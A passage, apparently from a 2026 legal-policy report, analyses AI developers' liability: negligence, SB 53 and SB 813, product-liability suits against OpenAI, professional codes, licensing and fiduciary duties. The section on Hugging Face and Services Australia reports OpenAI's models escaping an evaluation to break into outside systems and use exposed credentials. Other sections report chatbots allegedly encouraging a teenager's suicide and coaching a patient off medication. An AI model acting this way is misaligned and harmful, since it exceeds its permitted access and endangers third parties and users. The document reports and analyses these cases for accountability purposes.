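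If Halden also violated SB 53, Ruth could ask the court to presume Halden was negligent. California allows this presumption when a defendant, by breaking a law, injures someone the law was meant to protect in a way it was meant to prevent. Halden might reply that SB 53 is about incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, but the gas injured ten.

### When a company's own rules become evidence

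In a 1968 case over a collision with a police car, California's Supreme Court held that a jury could consider the police department's own safety rules as evidence of what careful driving required, but did not have to treat them as the legal standard. By the same reasoning, Halden's broken promise would count against it, but a jury could still decide that a reasonable company would have released the model without the test.

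Following a framework doesn't guarantee a developer a successful defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for failing to carry working radios that would have warned them of a storm. Few tugs carried them at the time, but the court reasoned that an entire industry can be careless. A court could likewise fault a developer for not taking an obvious precaution, even if every developer's framework left it out.

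Using a company's internal rules as evidence of negligence gives the company a reason to keep them vague. Future plaintiffs can quote a promise of outside testing but gain almost nothing from a statement that the company "may consult experts where appropriate", so its lawyers will prefer the second wording. New York's highest court partly addressed this problem in a 2005 case against the Metropolitan Opera, when it held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

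New York's approach rewards companies for setting themselves high standards, but it also deprives victims of evidence when a company fails to meet them. California's approach seems preferable for safety frameworks, because Halden could still explain to the jury that its promise went beyond normal practice. A vague promise also protects a company less than its lawyers might hope, since the company must take reasonable care whatever it promised. A company that keeps a specific promise has good evidence in its favour.

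California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026), takes a similar position on outside audits. The state will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, and has until January 2028 to set the criteria. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the arrangement as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January.

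The bill originally offered developers much more. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have affected Ruth's lawsuit very differently:

- At first, certification of the model at the time of an injury would have been an affirmative defence, which could have defeated her claim even if she proved everything else.
- In a later version, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless Ruth proved otherwise.
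- As enacted, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" her case.

The final text of SB 813 does not make a company liable solely because it failed to meet one of these standards, so it doesn't give an injured person a new claim. It also doesn't give an audited developer immunity or mention any special effect for a developer that follows its own framework.

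### Product liability

A product-liability claim focuses on the product more than on the company's conduct. In California, a design can be defective if it is more dangerous than ordinary consumers expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A company may also be liable for failing to warn of a risk it knew about or should have discovered. California's Supreme Court extended these protections to bystanders in 1969, so Ruth can bring this kind of claim, as Omar can.

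A framework could show that Halden knew about the risk and could have built a safer design. Halden's promise to build that design would matter less, because someone whose brakes fail can bring a claim even if no one promised that they would work.

Courts have not yet settled how well product liability rules written for goods like brakes fit chatbots. Developers can argue that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, or that its answers are speech. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge in an earlier case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the company's free-speech argument. The ruling did not decide whether the company was liable.

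### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Bloomberg Law described the suit as the first of its kind against the company. The Raines allege that ChatGPT isolated their son, encouraged his plans and helped him carry them out. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation, although ChatGPT would refuse requests for copyrighted text.

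The complaint cites the Preparedness Framework only as background. The Raines say that OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used, the day before Google was due to present its own model, and compressed months of planned safety tests into a week. They point out that the framework called for extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by experts and outside auditors. This may help show that OpenAI was in a hurry. It is weaker evidence about what caused Adam's death, because suicide was not among the catastrophic risks the framework tracked, and OpenAI could have completed every test for a risk such as biological weapons and still released the same chatbot.

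The Raines make fuller use of two other OpenAI documents. One is the Model Spec, which they say required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm but also to assume good intentions and not ask users what they meant. The other is the system card for GPT-5, a later model. From it, the family infers that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, even though it had designed the model for long conversations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. Both documents are about how the product behaved with someone like Adam.

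OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI also cited misuse and limited liability. A company can thus use contract terms that give users little help to defend itself when a user sues.

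On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together twelve lawsuits, including this one, over Matthew Raine's objection and paused them until a judge was assigned to manage them all. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the lawsuits as applying traditional product-liability theories to a new technology. The group has kept growing, and lawyers for four more plaintiffs, who sued in October, expected their cases to join it.

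One of the October cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family's lawsuit shows that people outside the United States can at least bring such claims in California. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* said the families were still learning whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

Bowen Wan's case resembles that of Leila, the invented user who damaged her liver by following a chatbot's advice about medicines. Wan, who was 31 and had epilepsy, died in February 2026 after allegedly following a ChatGPT plan to stop taking her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents also rely on the Model Spec. OpenAI had made refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule that users could not override, but gave its guidance on medical advice less authority.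 The parents argue that the company therefore knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

A plaintiff can use a company's document without claiming that the company broke it. The Wans, for example, complain that OpenAI chose to be strict about the wrong thing, though it may have followed the Model Spec exactly.

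### Bystanders in court

Several cases concern people hurt by a chatbot user. In one, a man killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that a judge let a federal lawsuit over the deaths continue alongside a similar one in state court. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was to blame.

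The lawsuits over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, raise the problem of duty most clearly. Michigan Public (2026) describes a complaint filed in April for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who was gravely injured. Her lawyers allege that months before the shooting, OpenAI's systems flagged the attacker's account for planning gun violence, and safety staff urged management to notify the authorities. Management allegedly closed the account instead, and the attacker opened another.

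Gebala's lawyers rely on guidance OpenAI published, though it isn't a safety framework. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports their claim that the attacker could get around the ban by following this guidance. If so, the guidance helps them show that the ban was a poor safeguard.

California psychotherapists may have to act when a patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable person. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, reports that on 18 November OpenAI told a federal court it should not be held to that standard. That position is somewhat persuasive, since a therapist knows a few patients well and a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users. But it is less persuasive if, as alleged, staff had already read and discussed the account, because OpenAI would not have had to search for the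 danger.

Other bystander cases are at a similar stage. In late November, OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss claims by survivors and victims' families over a shooting at Florida State University (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026). In April, a woman sued OpenAI in what Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents many of the plaintiffs, calls the first case of stalking facilitated by AI. Jane Doe's *Complaint* (2026) mentions OpenAI's "risk-management framework", but only to explain which part of the company was responsible for what.

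Edelson has also sued Google over a user of its Gemini chatbot who died by suicide, allegedly after the chatbot led him to attempt an attack near Miami's airport. A developer's framework would be more relevant if such an attack had succeeded and injured many people. Plaintiffs so far have mostly relied on what companies published about how their products behave, because they say ordinary conversations hurt them.

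### Hugging Face and Services Australia

Two bystanders in 2026 were organisations. One was Hugging Face, whose own security team discovered the break-in by OpenAI's models. The table combines OpenAI's July statement (OpenAI, 2026) with dates from its August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose models were responsible |
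| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own models were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly; by then the two security teams are working together |
| 28 July | OpenAI says the models also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services, and that it is notifying the owners |

OpenAI took a week to find out about its role, then made it public fairly quickly. Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and begun to reconstruct it when the two teams made contact. OpenAI offered to investigate jointly, gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted cybersecurity users, and helped it use OpenAI's models to strengthen its defences. OpenAI also promised a public technical report and brought in outside reviewers. Its July statement does not mention compensation.

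Neither of OpenAI's frameworks appears to have required this help. In the Frontier Governance Framework's incident procedure, OpenAI promises nothing to an organisation that its models attack. OpenAI said it would review the incident with the Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework. The review might prevent another break-in, but it doesn't repair anything for Hugging Face.

Hugging Face would probably have claims of its own. A federal anti-hacking law lets a company sue over intentional access to its computers without permission if it has lost at least $5,000. OpenAI could argue that it never intended its models to leave the test, and a court would have to decide whether the models' actions counted as the company's. Negligence doesn't require intent, but California courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as the expense of paying engineers to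 investigate a break-in, so Hugging Face might have to show that the models damaged its property.

The Preparedness Framework could help a claimant prove foreseeability, which is one part of a negligence case. OpenAI tracked cyber capability because a model might carry out serious attacks, so it would have difficulty arguing that it couldn't foresee this kind of harm. But Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its cooperation, and a company that expects to keep working with OpenAI has good reason not to sue.

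The other organisation was Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health scheme. OpenAI's July statement doesn't mention the June break-in at the Australian health statistics portal, which California cites in its lawsuit. In its 28 July update, the company said only that its models had accessed a few accounts in other evaluations.

Services Australia has even less to rely on in the frameworks than Hugging Face. The Seoul commitment to share sensitive information mentions only the governments of developers' home countries, which in OpenAI's case means the US government. Data-breach laws may require notifying people whose personal details are exposed, but they usually place that duty on the organisation that held the data. If the agent had reached patients' records, Services Australia would have had to tell the patients, and it could have done so only after discovering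 the intrusion or hearing about it from OpenAI.

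## How the frameworks compare with professional and industry codes

A doctor who seriously breaks the rules of medicine can lose the right to practise. California can sue a large AI developer that breaks its published framework, but it can't revoke a licence, because developers don't need one. Doctors, lawyers and engineers wrote much of their own codes, as AI developers did, and critics have long accused these professions of serving their own interests. The nuclear and chemical industries have also tried to police their own members, with very different results.

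### Whom the codes protect

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes a code for American engineers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has a code for people who work in computing. ACM (2018) describes it as "a contract among ourselves as professionals" and as a public statement of their responsibilities to society. The American Medical Association (AMA) has nine Principles of Medical Ethics. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct bind lawyers only once a state adopts them, usually with changes.

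| Code | Duties to clients, patients or employers | Duties to the public | Duties to colleagues | Duties to the profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Act as "faithful agents or trustees"; disclose conflicts of interest | Hold safety, health and welfare "paramount" | Give credit for their work; never falsely injure their reputations | Report suspected violations; uphold its honour |
| Computing professionals | Keep confidences; be open about a system's limits | Treat the public good as the primary consideration; avoid harm | Credit their work and review it constructively | Maintain high standards of competence and conduct |
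| Doctors | Treat the patient in their care as paramount; protect confidences | Help improve public health; support access to care | Respect their rights | Report incompetent or dishonest doctors |
| Lawyers | Be competent, loyal and discreet | Be honest with courts; help people who cannot pay | Treat opposing lawyers fairly | Report serious misconduct |
| AI safety frameworks | Few; OpenAI lists customer data among the assets it protects | Reduce severe risks; publish some results | None clearly owed, though some promises depend on rivals' safeguards | None; Anthropic makes recommendations to its industry |

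Professionals know things that their clients and the public don't, which gives them power over people who depend on them. *Codes of Professional Ethics* (Boddington, 2017) describes codes as a way to limit the misuse of that power. Developers have the same kind of advantage, since they know far more about their models than outsiders do. But unlike patients, who choose their doctor and can ask questions, most of the people the frameworks protect will never deal with the developer.

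All four professional codes contain duties to everyone in the table, so their differences appear mainly when those duties conflict. Suppose a client asks an engineer to approve a footbridge that she believes will collapse. Under NSPE's code, she must not sign plans that do not meet engineering standards. If the client insists, she must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. Her duty of confidentiality does not prevent her from notifying them, because the code exempts disclosures that it requires.

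The Model Rules let a lawyer who learns that a client's plan will almost certainly kill someone reveal it, and some states require the lawyer to do so. Doctors put a patient first while caring for them. ACM tells computing professionals to report signs of risk and says they may need to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. But it warns that misguided reports can do harm.

The frameworks are closest to the engineers' code. They put the public ahead of the customer, since their safeguards restrict users mainly to protect other people. But they contain nothing like Marta's duty to go to the authorities. If OpenAI's chief executive overruled the Safety Advisory Group, the Preparedness Framework would not require the group's members to tell anyone outside the company. NSPE's survey of engineering societies found that nearly all explicitly address taking concerns to authorities.

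The professional codes also have no equivalent of OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, so Marta cannot approve a weaker bridge on the grounds that another firm is building an even weaker one.

### Codes for people, frameworks for companies

The engineers' code binds individuals. In a note on whether it applies to corporations, NSPE explains that "real persons" perform professional services and set business policies, so working for a company does not exempt an engineer from the code. The code also forbids engineers to use a corporation as a "cloak" for unethical acts.

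A safety framework binds a company, so it may be hard to hold any particular person responsible. OpenAI, for example, did not say who had approved Astra's release. By contrast, when an engineer approves a bridge, their name and seal are on the plans.

In this respect the frameworks look more like the standards companies use to manage risk than like professional codes. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five frameworks with international risk management standards, some of which other industries have refined over decades. Those standards make top management accountable for managing risk and a separate body accountable for overseeing it. The frameworks usually assign responsibility to a named officer or committee, but most do not clearly commit the company to providing enough staff and money for the job.

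It makes sense to bind the company because it controls the budget, the release date and the computers, whereas an individual can only object or refuse to take part. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. The engineers had done much of what a professional code would require, short of going to an outside authority, but they had no power to stop the launch.

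A company's promise and an employee's duty would therefore work best together. Priya, the invented employee who reported a missing biological test, could point to her employer's framework to show that the test was required. If she also had a professional duty to report that it was missing, her employer would find it harder to dismiss her report as disloyalty.

### What happens after a breach

| Who breaks the rules | Who can complain | Who decides | Most severe penalty | Can they carry on working? |
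|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor | Anyone, to a state medical board | The board, usually with a majority of doctors | Loss of licence | Not as a doctor in that state |
| A lawyer | Anyone, to the state's disciplinary body | In the gravest cases, usually the state's highest court | Disbarment | Not as a lawyer in that state |
| A licensed engineer | Anyone, to a state licensing board | The board | Loss of licence | Yes, in many industrial jobs |
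| A member of ACM | An individual, to its ethics committee | ACM's officers or its governing Council | Expulsion | Yes |
| A large AI developer in California | Anyone can inform the Attorney General | A court, if the Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation | Yes |

Even in the established professions, the people a code protects usually cannot enforce it themselves. A patient can complain to a medical board, but the board decides whether to investigate, and it may settle with the doctor for less than the patient wants. To get compensation, the patient has to sue for malpractice. The American Bar Association likewise wrote in its Model Rules that breaking a rule should not by itself give anyone a right to sue, although a court may treat the breach as evidence.

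Professions have public bodies that can stop a dangerous practitioner from working. The European Commission comes closest to having this power over AI developers. It can order a company to withdraw a model, though the company could still train another.

Computing has professional codes but no general licence. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, points out that the main computing societies can do little more than expel a member, who can then go on working. ACM's procedures also limit enforcement. Complaints must normally be filed within 180 days of the alleged violation, but a fault in an AI system may take years to come to light. The chair of the ethics committee can decline to pursue a complaint. If a case reaches the full Council, a penalty takes effect only if three-fourths of all its members agree. The penalised member can then appeal to ACM's Appeals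 Committee.

ACM normally keeps its disciplinary proceedings confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly it applies the code. Communications of the ACM reports that some people want it to disclose more. ACM made an exception in 2021. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes how the Council voted unanimously to expel a professor who had repeatedly undermined the review of research papers. Among other things, he had passed reviewers' names to his student and arranged for reviewers to post comments the student had written. ACM also banned him from publishing in its journals and conference proceedings until 2036.

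That ban could seriously damage an academic's career, because academics need to publish. A programmer at an AI company who skipped a safety test might never have published with ACM and would lose very little from such a ban. The professor also mainly wronged other researchers, so the case is better evidence that ACM protects its own community than that it protects the public.

### Lenient boards and missing licences

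Licensing boards have a mixed record. In 2016 *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* reported on about 2,400 American doctors whom regulators had publicly disciplined for sexual misconduct involving patients since 1999. Half of them still had licences. The boards had the power to stop these doctors from practising but often chose a lesser penalty. One likely reason is that most board members are doctors, who may sympathise with a colleague whose career is at stake.

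Licensing boards can be stricter with outsiders than with their own profession. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent letters ordering non-dentists to stop selling teeth-whitening services. The Federal Trade Commission objected, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession is not immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it.

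Engineering has a different weakness, because many states let engineers at manufacturers and other industrial companies practise without a licence. Most American engineers don't have one. Marta needs a licence to approve a public footbridge, but she might not need one to design a car's brakes. An AI developer's staff would probably be exempt in the same way if states treated them as engineers. They could still join NSPE and follow its code, but no licensing board could bar them from practising if they broke it.

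These failures weaken the case for copying the professions, but they don't show that licences are useless. A board that is too lenient can become stricter, perhaps after embarrassing press coverage, while a body that lacks the power to stop anyone from working doesn't have that option.

### The 1847 medical code

The AMA adopted its first code of ethics in 1847, the year it was founded. It had three chapters:

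1. the duties of physicians to their patients, and of patients to their physicians;
2. the duties of physicians to each other and to the profession;
3. the duties of the profession to the public, and of the public to the profession.

The document thus gave obligations to patients and the public, although only doctors had agreed to it. Patients were supposed to choose a doctor with a regular medical education and promptly obey the doctor's instructions. The public was supposed to respect the profession and learn to distinguish it from quackery.

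The second chapter contains the best evidence that doctors wrote the code for their own benefit. It called on doctors in each town to adopt common rules about fees and to treat following them as a point of honour. It condemned advertising, which would have helped new doctors win patients from established ones. It also told doctors not to consult with anyone whose practice rested on an "exclusive dogma", a phrase aimed chiefly at homeopaths, who were then serious competitors.

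The third chapter is harder to explain as self-interest. Under it, doctors had to stay and treat the sick during an epidemic such as cholera, even at the risk of their own lives, and to treat the poor without charge. The profession as a whole may have gained respect from these sacrifices, but individual doctors took the risk and gave up the income.

Some rules were meant to protect both patients and doctors' incomes. Homeopathic remedies did not work, so keeping patients away from homeopaths could do both. But regular doctors were still bleeding their patients, which weakens the argument that such rules protected patients.

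The code became better for patients over time, often because of scandals. Mittelstadt describes the early version as paternalistic, followed by a gradual shift towards respecting patients' own choices. The crimes of Nazi doctors led to the Nuremberg Code on human experiments in 1947. Abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, led to new US rules in the 1970s. Some of the rules that helped doctors also lasted a long time. The AMA still restricted advertising in the 1970s, and stopped only after the Federal Trade Commission ordered it to and the courts upheld the order.

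### The engineers' ban on competitive bidding

Until the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers' code forbade engineers to compete for projects on price. A city that wanted a bridge could compare engineers' reputations and experience, but it had to choose one before discussing the fee. If they could not agree on a fee, the city could negotiate with another engineer.

The US government sued NSPE under the Sherman Act. NSPE argued that an engineer who won a job with a very low bid would cut corners, perhaps by spending too little time on the design or specifying cheaper materials, and that people might die as a result. This worry was reasonable, because cutting an engineer's fee saves a small part of the cost of a bridge, while a poor design can ruin the whole bridge.

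On 25 April 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the society. It held that the society's argument about the danger of low bids was not a defence, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The Court did not find that the engineers were insincere or that low bids were safe. It also noted that the ban was broad, covering all projects, simple or complicated, and all clients, however much they knew about engineering. Ethical rules that regulated competition without suppressing it could still be lawful.

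The trial court's order made NSPE withdraw the ban, and NSPE still prints a notice saying so at the end of its code. According to a statement by its executive committee, individual engineers may still refuse to bid, clients don't have to ask for bids, and engineers may lobby the government for laws that favour selection by quality. The principle behind the ruling also limits what AI developers can agree with each other about the pace of their work.

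A rule can protect the public and enrich the profession at the same time, so the fact that engineers gained from the ban on price competition doesn't prove that their talk of safety was a cover for higher fees. A better test is whether a narrower rule would have protected the public just as well. NSPE could have let engineers compete on price while forbidding any bid too low to pay for a safe design. Instead, it banned price competition even on the simplest jobs, so protecting its members' incomes was probably part of the reason.

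The same test gives different results for different parts of a safety framework. OpenAI's rule against deploying a "High" model without sufficient safeguards reduces the company's own sales, and it is hard to think of a narrower rule that would protect people equally well. OpenAI's right to withhold information is broader than safety requires, because the company can also redact material to protect its intellectual property.

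### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other power companies saw that another accident could close the whole industry. Later that year, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a US nuclear plant joined.

INPO inspects each site about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies' plants. It grades the plants and tells the companies' chief executives how they compare, but does not publish the grades. A bad grade embarrasses an executive in front of his peers and can raise the company's insurance premiums.

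Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, credits it with greatly improving how the industry ran its plants. Emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, became much rarer. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also became stricter after the accident.

The case of the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, suggests that INPO's peer pressure depended on a government regulator that was willing to close a plant. INPO had criticised Peach Bottom for years, but its owner did not fix the problems. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and its top executives soon left.

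Neither INPO nor the regulator catches everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that, over several years, acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

Like nuclear operators, AI developers have some reason to care how their competitors behave, because a catastrophe caused by one company's model could bring harsh regulation for all of them. But in the 1980s most power companies had a monopoly in their own region. If the Peach Bottom plant closed, a company in Georgia did not gain its customers, and could help the plant recover at little risk to its own business. If OpenAI had to withdraw ChatGPT, many of its users would probably go to Anthropic or Google within days. An AI company therefore risks more by sharing what it knows, and benefits more from a rival's failure, than a nuclear operator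 did.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the main US chemical industry association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part. Members committed to better practice in areas such as preventing pollution, preparing for emergencies and talking to people who lived near their plants.

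In its early years, the programme relied largely on companies to report their own progress. No independent inspector checked these reports, and the association had no explicit penalty for members that fell behind.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care in a 2000 study. US factories have to report their toxic chemical releases to the federal government, so the two could compare members of the association with similar companies outside it. They found that members had cleaned up more slowly than non-members. They concluded that it is difficult for an industry to regulate itself without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

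The study does not show that joining the programme made companies pollute more. Members and non-members may have differed in ways the data did not capture, and companies reported their own emissions. Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that participating plants polluted more than comparable ones, but their separate work found that participating plants had fewer accidents.

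The companies' incentives may explain the difference. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and can kill its own workers, while the effects of a slow leak fall mostly on the neighbours. If so, a voluntary programme may work fairly well against harms that also affect its members and badly against those that affect only outsiders. AI developers' promises to prevent theft of their models would then deserve more confidence than their promises to prevent a novice from making a pathogen.

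The chemical industry's trade association later began to require outside certification of its members, and INPO had relied on inspection from the start. AI developers had neither outside certification nor inspection when they made the Seoul commitments, which resemble early Responsible Care more than INPO. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could move them closer to the nuclear model if it can inspect and penalise members, but it would still lack a regulator like the one that closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

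### Four differences between medicine and AI

AI ethics borrowed a good deal from medicine. By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published AI principles, many of which resembled the classic principles of medical ethics, such as preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy. Mittelstadt argued that such principles would achieve less in AI because the field lacked four things that support them in medicine.

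1. Common aims and fiduciary duties. Doctors share the goal of promoting a patient's health and have a legal duty to put that patient's interests first. AI has no equivalent of the patient, and companies' main duties of this kind are to their shareholders.
2. A professional history. Medicine has spent centuries working out what a good doctor does, partly by learning from terrible failures. AI developers come from many fields and share no such tradition.
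3. Proven methods for applying principles. Hospitals have ethics committees and a long record of difficult cases. AI developers had to decide for themselves what a word like "fairness" required.
4. Accountability. A negligent doctor may face a lawsuit and the loss of a licence. An AI developer mostly faced damage to its reputation.

The safety frameworks, which came later, have narrowed some of these differences. A capability threshold is much more specific than a principle about preventing harm, and developers now have several years' experience of applying thresholds, including in awkward cases such as Astra. SB 53 has added some legal accountability in California. These changes mainly affect the third and fourth differences.

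The first difference between medicine and AI development has changed least. Mittelstadt acknowledges that hospitals also face financial pressure, but notes that strict regulation keeps them from putting profit ahead of patients. AI developers can still decide, within broad legal limits, how much commercial pressure to accept.

Research on professional codes supports Mittelstadt's doubts about voluntary rules. He cites a study in which the ACM's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a review which found that having a code makes no detectable difference to unethical behaviour, and that codes have an effect only when organisations enforce them and make them part of their culture. Most of this research concerns ordinary workplaces, so it may not apply fully to a framework that a company's chief executive has to consult before a release.

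### Licensing AI engineers

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) proposes giving AI developers' staff the kind of professional standing that Marta has. It begins with an employee who discovers that a tool for screening job applicants discriminates against minorities. If she refuses to work on it, her employer can replace her with someone who will, so she loses her job and society gains nothing. The paper recommends a mandatory licence, binding its holders to a professional code, for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI. Any replacement would then have to follow the same code, and would lose the licence for doing the work she refused.

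Licensing engineers could also ease competitive pressure between companies. If no licensed engineer would train a dangerous model without safeguards, a careful company would not have to worry that a careless one would hire people to do it. But the licence would have to apply in every country with a serious developer. Strümke and colleagues also recognise that large companies might gain influence over the organisations that write the professional code.

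The Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma makes a similar proposal. In an interview published by the university, she argues that engineers know when a product is causing harm, while injured people often cannot show that a safer design was possible. If engineers could be liable for malpractice, they would have a strong reason to refuse dangerous work, and employers who paid for their insurance would have a reason to listen. She also expects a professional board to make engineers share safety discoveries that companies now keep secret, as surgeons share techniques that save lives.

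Critics have told Sharma that AI is too young a field to have standard practices, that licensing would discourage innovation, and that licensing boards tend to protect their own members from competition and discipline. Her replies are of uneven strength:

- She says that AI development already has standards, and that a profession can accept several schools of thought as long as each has scientific support. This is convincing for ordinary software testing, but less so for measuring whether a model is deceiving its developers, where specialists still disagree about which tests work.
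- She distinguishes discovery from sales. Researchers could continue to explore, and fewer bad products would reach the public. But a frontier model can be dangerous before anyone sells it, as Hugging Face learned.
- She accepts the worry about boards and suggests filling half the seats with people from other fields, or barring board members from practising while they serve. Either would probably have helped in the North Carolina dentists' case.

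It is also unclear who would need a licence. Frontier models are built by large teams that may include physicists, biologists and contractors, and Mittelstadt notes that a fault can rarely be traced to one person. One solution would be to license only the people who approve a test report or a release, much as an engineer seals the plans for a bridge. Haupt (2019), in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, notes growing criticism of occupational licensing but defends well-designed schemes as a useful sign of competence.

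The council that writes the licensing exams for American engineers introduced one for software engineers in 2013 but ended it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers asked for the licence, so few engineers had a reason to get one. A mandatory licence would avoid that problem, but it could become less effective if AI models take over the work. Anthropic already plans for models that could replace its own researchers, and the threat of losing a licence would not constrain such models.

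Professional status could even make it harder for injured people to sue. In an ordinary negligence case, such as the tugboat case, a court can find a whole industry careless. In a malpractice case, however, Communications of the ACM's *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* explains that a jury normally has to judge a doctor by the customs of medicine. No US court has yet treated software developers as professionals in this sense.

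The article favours doing so, because experts can reasonably disagree about how to build software and even good software has faults. It also argues that courts would then give real weight to a code of ethics that reflected how developers actually worked. Under the ordinary rule, Ruth, the bystander whom Halden's untested model helped to injure, can argue that every developer should wait for an outside test. Halden could defeat that argument under the professional rule by showing that developers customarily don't wait. But the professional rule makes more sense for a patient, who accepts some risk in the hope of a cure, than for someone who never used the product.

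Sharma mentions that doctors first opposed licensing and began to support it when patients' lawsuits threatened them. This suggests why AI companies might one day ask for licensing, though it does not make licensing a bad idea.

### Fiduciary duties to users

A fiduciary is someone who must act in another person's interest, as a trustee does when managing a child's inheritance. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers of AI assistants can have fiduciary duties to their users. The developer controls how the assistant behaves and can change it at any time. Users cannot inspect or control those choices, and they rely on the assistant more as they tell it more about themselves.

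Having a lot of power over users is not enough to make a developer their fiduciary, because employers have a lot of power over employees without being their fiduciaries. According to Lange, the developer must also have undertaken to act for the user. It can do this by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned and invites people to depend on it. A contract that denies the undertaking does not necessarily cancel it, which could matter to users whose terms of service offer the product "as is".

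The developer would then owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. It might breach its duty of loyalty, for example, by training an assistant to keep people talking when this was bad for them. It would also have to watch for harm across all its users and tell them about important changes. A developer could breach these duties even if nobody was hurt, whereas a negligence claim requires an injury.

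Suppose Leila, who damaged her liver by following a chatbot's advice, had used the chatbot for months and told it about her illnesses and medicines. Lange's argument would apply well to her, and she could complain that the developer had not been candid about how unreliable the advice was. The argument would apply much less well if she had asked only one question, and it might not apply at all if she had run a freely available model on her own computer.

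The idea builds on legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal that the law treat online companies as fiduciaries for the information they collect about people. In a 2019 critique, Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that company directors already owe their loyalty to shareholders, and that a company that profits by holding people's attention can hardly promise to put those people first. They also feared that the fiduciary label would make companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as reducing the companies' market power.

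The point about shareholders is somewhat weaker for AI developers. Anthropic and the company through which OpenAI does business are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so a new fiduciary duty would have to give users their own right to sue.

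Even then, a fiduciary duty for AI developers would not help Ruth, who was never a user. It might even work against her, because loyalty to a user can conflict with protecting other people. If staff see that a user seems to be planning a shooting, as lawyers allege happened before the attack in Tumbler Ridge, a duty of loyalty might make the company more reluctant to call the police. The fiduciary duty would need an exception for threats to life, like those lawyers and therapists have.
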